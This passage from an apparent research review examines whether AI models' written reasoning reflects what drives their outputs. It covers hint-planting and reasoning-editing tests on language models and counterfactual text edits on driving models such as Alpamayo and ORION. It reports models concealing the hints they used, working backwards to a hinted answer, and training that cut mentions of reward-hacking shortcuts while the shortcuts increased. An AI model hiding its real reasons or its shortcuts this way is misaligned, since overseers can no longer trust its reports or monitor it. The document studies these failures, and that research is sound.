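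The restriction doesn't determine which logged variable was the cause, and the HEXAR tests suggest that a language model should not pick it out of a long log. A causal program can identify the cause instead, and the language model can then put it into words. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) built such a program for robots controlled by a behaviour tree, a chart of checks and actions that the robot works through in order. They ran simulated robots twice, changing one starting fact between runs, and used the program to explain the first difference in behaviour. In all 883 comparisons where the behaviour differed, the changed fact was among the program's explanations. However, in the more realistic of their two tests, the program gave nearly ten explanations on average, while a passenger would want only one.

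A network that steers directly from camera images has no list of decision variables to log, so developers can treat the language model's explanations as suggestions to test. Researchers at Valeo tested such suggestions with the image edits that Zablocki describes. A language model had proposed 13 possible reasons why the network judged that the car could not turn right, including a wet road and many streetlights.

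Neither arrangement helps if the log leaves out the cause. Love, Gebellí and colleagues note that the detail a robot records limits the quality of its explanations, and they recommend logging key events beyond those developers expect to need. The behaviour-tree program can also miss a cause if its model of the robot omits a connection. Suppose the taxi's log kept only objects that the software had classified as vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians. The log would omit the unclassified reflection, leaving the man as the only recorded object near the car. A language model restricted to that log would generate the explanation that the taxi had yielded to him, and this would pass the automatic check because he was in the log.

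Engineers could catch this by rerunning the planner on the logged variables alone. If the planner doesn't brake, the log is missing something, and the message should be that the recorded data don't explain the stop.

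## How far language models' stated reasons match what drives their answers

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, so the text may affect the answer. Vehicle and robot developers borrowed this written reasoning, often called chain of thought, from text models, and researchers are borrowing the methods for checking it. The two basic tests are to plant a cue in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, and to edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

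### Planting a cue

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor favours B, and the model switches to B. Unless the switch was due to chance variation between runs, the added information caused it, so faithful reasoning should mention the professor's view.

In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put solved examples before each question, with the right answer always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. The models wrote detailed arguments for B even when it was wrong.

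Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train "reasoning models" that write at length before answering. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six types of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, the models' reasoning mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

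Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned it in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the type of hint, falling to 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

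Using a keyword search, Young also found that the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a car that logged its full reasoning but showed the passenger a one-line summary would be showing the less complete text.

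The kind of influence may matter even more. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is.

The test also works only on models that use the planted hints. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 used them much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the test less informative. Such a model's explanations could still leave out influences that nobody had planted.

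### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning but kept the question the same. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning, which averaged four sentences. They then cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time.

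If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of reasoning as after four, the last three sentences made no difference to the answer. The researchers plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the original answer and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, however little of the reasoning remained. They calculated a similar score after inserting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there.

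| Questions | Score, reasoning cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic, from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% on the easier science questions. Reasoning can also determine an answer without improving it. On the logic questions, the answers often depended on the reasoning text, but accuracy rose by only one point.

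In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the share of the population with at least four is 0.3 × 0.24, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, so it was clearly using that reasoning. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning improves a model's accuracy through something other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time did not explain the benefit. Rewording it made little difference to accuracy, so the choice of words probably did not carry hidden information. The result with the dots may not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use meaningless filler did benefit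 from it.

Model size also affected how much the answers depended on the reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the answers depended less on the reasoning as the models grew and as the sums got easier, probably because written reasoning adds little when a model can already answer the question.

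Tests that edit a model's written reasoning can mislead. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often copied a wrong final value planted in their reasoning, while cutting off the ending had less effect. Copying that value shows that a model uses the last line of its reasoning, but not that it needed the earlier steps. Barez and colleagues add that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer might change merely because the text is strange. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model that has memorised 12 × 12 = 144 will still give 12 as the square root of 144 after that step is deleted.

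Each test can also miss problems that the other detects. For example, a model may follow its reasoning closely after a hint has already skewed that reasoning. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried to reduce both problems by splitting a question into smaller ones and having the model answer each separately, without seeing the original question or any hint in it. Misleading cues then cut accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 11.3 for ordinary reasoning, and the answers depended more on the written reasoning. However, overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%.

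### Comparing the words with the computation

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not independently observe how the model reached its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic partly did so for Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing which of its internal features contributed to an output. According to Barez and colleagues, when the model added 36 and 59, some features worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

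That description came after the answer, so it is evidence about after-the-fact explanation. In another case from the same research, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. The internal trace showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would produce the hinted answer.

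Barez and colleagues think the design of these models makes such gaps likely. A model processes many things in parallel and may reach an answer by several routes, but a written explanation usually describes only one. They concede that much of the evidence about models' internal processing comes from smaller models.

### Training that changed the words

Training can widen the gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small existing training run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training a model on its written reasoning. During the run, language about shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended, became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention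 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. The number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the fall.

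OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its models during training, but it found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The harm from such exposure probably depends on how strongly the reasoning affects the reward.

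Rewarding a vehicle's explanations for how they sound is risky. If a radar fault makes the vehicle brake, a model trained on riders' ratings could get better ratings by no longer mentioning the fault. The fault and the braking would remain, and engineers would find the fault harder to detect. Google's result doesn't come from driving, but it shows that training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour.

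### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's behaviour unless someone verifies it. The reasoning must identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, but it need not list every internal computation. In their hypothetical driving example, a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers would then look for a detection failure, although the system had detected the cyclist and misclassified it.

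A later version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about language models' written reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the models' computation. Among papers on autonomous robots, the figure was 14 of 37, or 38%. The first version (2025) counted 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems, or 63%, so the estimate depends on how the papers are chosen and classified.

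Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that failing to mention a hint may make reasoning incomplete without making it unfaithful. When they planted hints in tests of three small models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Yet replacing some of that reasoning with dots changed the answer, up to 60% of the time in one setting, so the reasoning affected the answer even though it left out the hint. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the reasoning without being named in it.

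They also argue that a model may mention the hint if it gets more attempts. They sampled the reasoning 128 times per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, that chance was close to 90% with 16 samples. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples barely raised it.

This gives less reason to trust explanations in vehicles than it first seems to, because a passenger reads only one explanation. If a model mentioned a hint in one sample out of eight on average, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 88%, but a single explanation would leave out the cause seven times out of eight.

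A different defence is that a model's reasoning can be useful without being a complete account. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats it as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and reports experiments suggesting that it might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini models often used simple hints without disclosing them, but rarely did so with hints that took several steps to work out, because the models needed to write those steps down.

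Lanham and colleagues' algebra results fit this view, and Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may be part of the necessary computation in hard tasks. The remaining disagreement is largely about what people may conclude without a further check. Which tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning can also change, because a model that can do more steps internally has less need to write them out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

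### What carries over to machines that move

The tests used on language models can also be applied to vehicles and robots, and researchers have begun to apply them to driving. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that reasoning generated for a system that doesn't use it plays no role in that system. This could be true of vision-language-action models whose action head does not depend on the generated text.

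In vehicles that accept spoken or typed instructions, a passenger's words can act much like a planted cue. If a passenger mentions being late and the car then drives faster, its stated reason might be light traffic. An engineer could replay the drive without the remark and see whether the speed changed.

Percentages such as the 25% rate on exam questions with planted hints are little help in estimating how often a car would misstate its reasons. But driving models may also rely more on their written reasoning when the task is harder. Braking for a stopped car is probably easy for a trained driving network, so its reasoning may matter as little there as it did for the easier science questions. It might matter much more in working out what to do about a burning vehicle.

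Continuous actions make the editing test harder to score. A text model's answer either changes from B to C or it doesn't, but a trajectory may shift by a few centimetres after any edit, even one that only rewords a sentence. Researchers need a paraphrase control to tell how much of the shift comes from the change in meaning.

Vehicles also have little time to reason. At 40 km/h, a taxi covers about 22 metres in two seconds, so if it reasoned for that long, it would pass an object 15 metres ahead before it finished. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to keep the text brief, which leaves less room to mention every cause. Generating 16 versions because one might mention the right cause is impractical during an emergency stop.

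Cameras make it harder to test whether a car's written reasoning drives its actions. If an engineer deletes the sentence "a pedestrian is crossing" and the car still brakes, the car may have ignored its reasoning, or the text and the camera image, which still shows the pedestrian, may each have been enough to make it stop. A car should brake for a visible pedestrian whatever its text contains, so a design that gives the written reasoning less influence may sometimes be safer.

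## Driving models that write their reasoning before they steer

A driving model's written reasoning can affect its steering only if the part that computes the trajectory takes the text as input. In OmniDrive, that part doesn't, so Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left the model out of their tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

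Researchers have tested four models whose design allows the text to affect the trajectory: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. The results differ between models, and three studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about the newest, Alpamayo 1.5.

### How the text reaches the trajectory

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct connection between the written reasoning and the vehicle's movements. Language models generate text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from those before it. *AutoVLA* adds tokens that stand for physical movements, and the model generates them after its reasoning, in the same sequence. If the reasoning contains "a pedestrian is crossing", every movement token after it can depend on that sentence as well as on the camera images.

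In ORION, the connection between the written reasoning and the steering is much narrower. At each step, its language model writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision. It then condenses this text and the images into one planning token, a list of numbers. According to *ORION* (2025), a separate planner generates the trajectory from that token. The planner never receives the words, so a sentence about a pedestrian can affect the trajectory only by changing those numbers.

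Alpamayo writes a single sentence of reasoning, such as one about stopping for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A smaller network, the trajectory generator, then refines random numbers in ten steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures for the next 6.4 seconds. At every step it can use what the language model computed from the images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the design, argues that the decisions in the text should "directly condition or control" the trajectory. The design allows this but doesn't guarantee it, because the generator could get everything it needs from the images.

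Alpamayo learned to write its sentences from explanations of recorded human driving, some written by paid annotators and some by the language model GPT-5. NVIDIA required the annotators to pick possible causes from the two seconds before the driver acted, so they couldn't cite later events, a weakness of earlier collections. But like the annotators of Kim and colleagues' dashboard videos, they were onlookers guessing at a human driver's reasons.

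### How far a trajectory moves

When researchers edit the text, they need to measure how much the trajectory changes. Most use average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two positions planned for moment i. If two trajectories have four points each, with gaps of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 metres, the ADE is 0.5 metres. The gap at the last point, 1.2 metres, is the final displacement error.

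ADE usually compares a model's trajectory with a human driver's, so a low value means accurate driving. In an editing test, it compares the model's trajectories before and after the edit, so a high value means only that the edit changed the trajectory a lot, for better or worse.

### Training with and without reasoning

In an early study, *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps a model to drive. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples. Each had camera images, a text giving the car's speed, recent path and route, and an explanation of what the human driver did next. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after receiving the driver's actual path. They then trained copies of a vision-language model with different parts of this information and tested them on scenes from a public benchmark.

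| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE from human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle and route text, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| Images, vehicle and route text | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| Vehicle and route text only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

These figures are for three seconds of driving. In an open-loop test, researchers only record the trajectory, while in a closed-loop test the car follows it, which changes the next input. Training with reasoning made almost no difference to either score, but removing the text about speed, path and route made a large difference.

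Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the plan doesn't depend on it. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate plans did not change this finding.

The third row of the table weakens this argument. A model that never saw the road drove as well as one that did, so in most of these scenes the car's speed and recent path must have been enough to predict the next three seconds. Reasoning about a pedestrian can't raise the score in a scene where the pedestrian doesn't affect the car's path. The compared models were also trained separately, so the one trained without reasoning may have learned another way to drive equally well, even if the one trained with reasoning uses its text.

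Song and colleagues also ran more direct tests. They replaced the driving decision in the trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue to its plan. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. This is an intervention on a fixed model's reasoning, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as having none. But Song and colleagues reported a score instead of the distance the trajectory moved, so the test could miss shifts too small to lose points.

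The paper's most convincing test mirrored the car's recent path without changing the images, so a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. The model reversed its planned manoeuvre, but its reasoning still supported the original direction in every sample inspected, so a passenger could have read a sensible explanation for a left turn while the car planned to go right.

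They also measured the model's attention as it generated the plan. In the last layer, 27% went to the text about the vehicle and route, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. The low figure for images fits the other results. But the 19% for the reasoning is not negligible, and attention to an input does not prove that it influenced the plan.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that planning with reasoning was up to 12% more accurate in challenging cases than planning by a version that only predicted trajectories. The choice of harder scenes may explain the difference from Song and colleagues' result. But better driving wouldn't show that the sentence written on a particular trip affected that trip. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that written reasoning may help most during training, after which a model can act well without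 relying on the words. Researchers have to change the words while a model drives to find out whether it uses them.

### High agreement without influence

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, did this in a driving simulator with ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers first measured how often the text and the movement agreed. They used three language models to judge whether each text called for speeding up, slowing down or holding speed, then compared this with the speed the driving model planned. They counted a match if any reasonable reading of the text fitted the planned speed.

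ORION had the highest agreement, ranging from 74% to 100% depending on the type of scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% when a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, partly because the model braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for slowing down. But at speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, it planned to hold its speed in all but one of 2,125 cases, whether the text called for speeding up or slowing down.

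That evidence alone would suggest that ORION's reasoning is more faithful than Alpamayo's. Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the text at each step and left all other inputs unchanged. To check the method, they first put each model's own text back in through the same process. Alpamayo's trajectories were identical to the originals, and ORION's differed by less than 2 millimetres three seconds ahead. Any larger change therefore had to come from the new words.

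For ORION, they took a text that the model had generated while braking and used it throughout a drive down an empty street. The text mentioned a car 30 metres ahead but recommended keeping the same speed. It shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and replacing every word with "depicts", which is common in ORION's scene descriptions, shortened it by 0.846 metres.

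Sentences about a pedestrian in the lane, an animal in the lane or a red light should have made ORION slow down, but each made it plan to travel about 0.2 metres further. When the car drove with the pedestrian text, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second.

ORION's text affects its movement, but not through the meaning of the words. The text and the trajectory probably agree so often because both respond to the same images. The text is also unreliable as a description. When ORION was within 10 metres of a red light and its text mentioned the light, the text gave the right colour only 54% of the time. In a manual check of 126 texts, 14.3% contradicted themselves.

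### A sentence that slows an empty road

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to meaning. Nguyen and colleagues gave it sentences in its usual style while it drove on empty simulated roads.

| Replacement sentence | Planned distance over 2 s, urban road | Planned distance over 2 s, suburban road | Distance driven after 5.9 s, urban road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.23 m | +0.2 m (may be chance) |
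| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | −0.35 m | −0.33 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a stationary car in the lane | −0.39 m | −0.33 m | −20.1 m |

The change to each plan was small. A car at the simulator's top speed of 8.5 metres per second covers 17 metres in two seconds, and 0.39 metres is about 2% of that. The changes added up because the false sentence was there at every step, and each slightly shorter plan left the car slower for the next one. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

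On the suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 often got stuck when its text was left unchanged. The text mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When the text was replaced with the sentence about accelerating on a clear road, it finished every time. The invented speed bumps may therefore have been a faithful but inaccurate explanation of why the car stood still, like "Braking for an object ahead" in the taxi with the radar fault. The test doesn't prove this, because the new sentence also called for acceleration. An empty or neutral sentence would have separated the effect of removing the speed bumps from the effect of calling for acceleration.

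The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road and told the model continuously that the road was clear. The car always stopped without this false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect on how the model responded to a stopped car that filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues infer that text can override the cameras only when an obstacle is not very conspicuous. They ran only four trials per arrangement, but the pattern makes sense if the trajectory generator weighs the text against the images.

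Alpamayo R1 responded in the same directions but much more weakly, by 4 to 7 centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo 1.5's larger response to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and movement. They also say the newer version has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference.

These experiments have two other limits. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on images of real roads, and the simulator's unfamiliar images probably weakened the cameras' influence, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds. They also tested ORION with shuffled words but didn't do the same with Alpamayo. Because "accelerate" and "stop" had opposite effects, Alpamayo is unlikely to have been reacting to words regardless of their meaning, but a test that separates meaning from wording would be better.

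### Edits measured against a rewording

Manalu and colleagues ran that kind of test on recordings of real roads. They took each model's own reasoning and changed it in five ways:

- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision, for instance from "nudge right" to "nudge left".
- They negated the decision using a fixed template.
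- They swapped in a decision from another scene.

For every scene, they also made a paraphrase control by rewording the text without changing its meaning. They subtracted the effect of this rewording from the effect of each edit. Suppose that changing "stop" to "continue" moves a trajectory by 0.9 metres, and rewording the original sentence moves it by 0.3 metres. Only the remaining 0.6 metres can count as an effect of the changed meaning.

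To judge whether such a distance is large, they blanked the same model's camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives the results as ADE, with the paraphrase effect subtracted from the figures for text edits.

| Model and set of scenes | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 m | 0.196 m | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 m | 0.261 m | 2.58 m |
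| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 m | −0.018 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 3.28 m |

Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than rewording it, which supports the finding from the simulator. Despite AutoVLA's direct connection, removing its text changed its driving more than reversing the decision in the text did. AutoVLA seems to need some text in that position but to depend much less on the text's meaning. The same pattern appeared in both sets of scenes.

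Alpamayo 1.5's path shifted most when the decision changed. It moved 0.639 metres, which is 19.5% of the 3.28-metre shift when the cameras were blanked. The shifts for the other two changes of meaning were similar, at 18.3% for the negated decision and 14.5% for the swapped one. Alpamayo R1 was less consistent. Its path moved 0.483 metres after a rewrite but only 0.101 metres after a negation, although both edits reversed the decision.

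Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence had practically no more effect than rewording it, although a false sentence had a large effect. These results are consistent, since the generator can reach the same trajectory without the sentence when it agrees with the images, but the trajectory shifts part of the way towards the text when the two conflict. So the sentence can influence the car, but on an ordinary drive the car would usually have done the same without it.

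### What 19.5% is a percentage of

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak. But the 19.5% figure doesn't mean that the text accounts for a fifth of the decision. Blanking the cameras is an extreme event that may never have occurred in a model's training, and the distance that blanking produces has no fixed relation to how far the car should move if it followed the text.

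That distance depends on the manoeuvre. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 71 metres in 6.4 seconds if it holds its speed, but stops after 21 metres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The ADE between these trajectories is about 19 metres, so a shift of 0.639 metres would mean that the car had almost entirely failed to follow an instruction to stop. If the edit instead changed a half-metre nudge to the right into a half-metre nudge to the left, the two trajectories would never be more than a metre apart, and a shift of 0.639 metres could mean that the car had followed the edit completely.

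The published average combines speed and direction edits. It would help to report the two separately and to compare each shift with the one the new decision calls for. The researchers could probably do both with their existing data, because they had already labelled every decision by speed and direction to choose their edits.

### Removing the object from the picture

The same study also tested the other part of the explanation, the object given as the reason. The researchers found the object in the camera images, erased it along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. Five people had rated the quality of the erasing method at 4.61 out of 5, and the researchers discarded images with visible traces.

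The new text never treated the missing object as still there, whereas a model that merely recited common reasons would sometimes have kept mentioning it. This shows that the text follows the images. The evidence that the object had affected the steering was weaker, because the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't count them.

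### A nudge on a bend

Manalu and colleagues also checked, without editing anything, whether each model's trajectory ended on the side given in its text, using only scenes where the text specified left or right. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one set and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, both slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

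The scoring method may partly explain why this result looks so bad for Alpamayo. Many of the model's sentences are about nudges. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset to increase clearance, and one that crosses the lane line as a brief move followed by a return. The car may be back in the middle of its lane after six seconds, in which case the last point of the trajectory would not show the nudge.

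Bends make this worse. A gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres carries the road about 5 metres to the left over a distance of 71 metres (71² / (2 × 500)). A car that moves half a metre to the right to pass a parked van, as its text describes, still ends up about 4.5 metres to the left of the line it was originally pointing along, so the test would count this as a contradiction.

If bends in both directions are about equally common, agreement for nudges should be close to 50%, and the trajectories labelled left and right should end in much the same place. Both were true of Alpamayo 1.5, for which the typical endpoints of the two groups were 1 centimetre apart. For AutoVLA they were 7 metres apart, which is more like turning at a junction than nudging. The study doesn't separate nudges from turns, so its tests of the two models may have been very different.

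Curvature can't explain every mismatch between the text and the trajectory. In the scene with the erased truck, the road stayed the same, yet the trajectory didn't follow when the text changed from right to left. Comparisons within a single scene are the way to settle the question. A researcher could supply "nudge left" and "nudge right" for the same images and measure the widest sideways gap between the two trajectories. Any bend in the road would affect both equally.

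### Questions about causes, and five sentences at a green light

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the third study of Alpamayo 1.5, reached the most negative conclusion. The researchers sorted the things visible in recorded street scenes into three groups. Active things, such as a green light the car is driving through, affect what the car is doing. Dormant things, such as a pedestrian beside a crosswalk, could soon affect it. Distractors have no plausible effect. The researchers used these labels to produce 7,285 questions about causes. An independent check of 365 of them found three errors.

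Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family on which Alpamayo is based, answered 70.6% correctly. Driving training seems to have removed much of Alpamayo's ability to answer such questions, although a model trained to write one sentence about its next move may also do poorly because the question format is unfamiliar. The questions are about a car driven by a person, so they test how well a model understands the scene, not whether it describes its own behaviour accurately. Across all 13 models tested, scores on the questions barely correlated with accuracy in predicting the driver's path.

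The researchers also asked the models to plan under an altered premise, for example that a green light had been red. They had prepared 1,000 reference trajectories, which a language model and planning software generated and a further check screened for collisions. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5's stayed the same in 34% and changed substantially in the right direction in 16.8%. The images still showed the original scene, so a model that relied on them over the altered premise would do badly on this test, even though relying on them might be desirable in real driving.

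Finally, they tested whether written reasoning affects the trajectory. They used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight ahead through a green light, and replaced the reasoning with five incompatible versions:

- A pedestrian is approaching, so be cautious.
- The light has turned red, so brake at once.
- Accelerate through the junction.
- Turn left.
- Turn right.

They repeated the test while hiding the camera images, the car's recent motion, or both. Alpamayo 1.5's five trajectories stayed close together every time. Another driving model, OpenREAD, did respond to the text once the camera images were hidden. Chembu and colleagues call the driving models' reasoning "ornamental" and suggest that current models generally produce it alongside the trajectory without using it.

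### Why the studies of Alpamayo 1.5 disagree

For the same model, Nguyen and colleagues report a strong causal effect of the text, Manalu and colleagues report a weak one, and Chembu and colleagues report none. The studies used different images, scenes, manoeuvres and measures, and each difference might explain part of the disagreement.

The simulator may well have exaggerated the text's influence, because unfamiliar images would make the model rely less on the cameras and more on the text. If a false sentence causes steady extra braking, the gap grows with the square of time, so the simulator's gap of 0.39 metres after 2 seconds would grow to roughly 4 metres after 6.4 seconds. On real images, Manalu and colleagues found an average gap of only 2.1 metres at the end of the trajectory when they rewrote the decision. The comparison is loose, because their edits included changes of direction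 and they subtracted the effect of rewording, but it suggests that the simulator exaggerated an effect that also exists on real roads.

Chembu and colleagues used real street scenes, so simulated images can't explain why they found that the text had no influence. Their scenes were probably still somewhat unfamiliar to Alpamayo, because they came from nuScenes, a different collection from the one that supplies the model's usual input format. But the text had no influence even when they hid all the camera images, which is when its influence should have been greatest.

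The difference between empty and busy roads may well explain why the text's average effect on real roads was moderate. Many of those scenes contained something conspicuous, and in the simulator conspicuous obstacles cancelled the text's effect. But the difference doesn't explain the result from the green-light scene, where the car was accelerating straight ahead at an open junction. The simulated urban road was also empty and had a green light, and there a sentence about a pedestrian slowed the car at once.

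The type of manoeuvre accounts for another part of the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues changed only what the text said about speed, while the evidence against Alpamayo from Manalu and colleagues is most damaging on direction. The model might follow its text when it slows down and disregard it when it steers, but the trouble with nudges and bends makes this hard to judge. The five sentences at the green light covered both speed and direction, and none of them had any effect.

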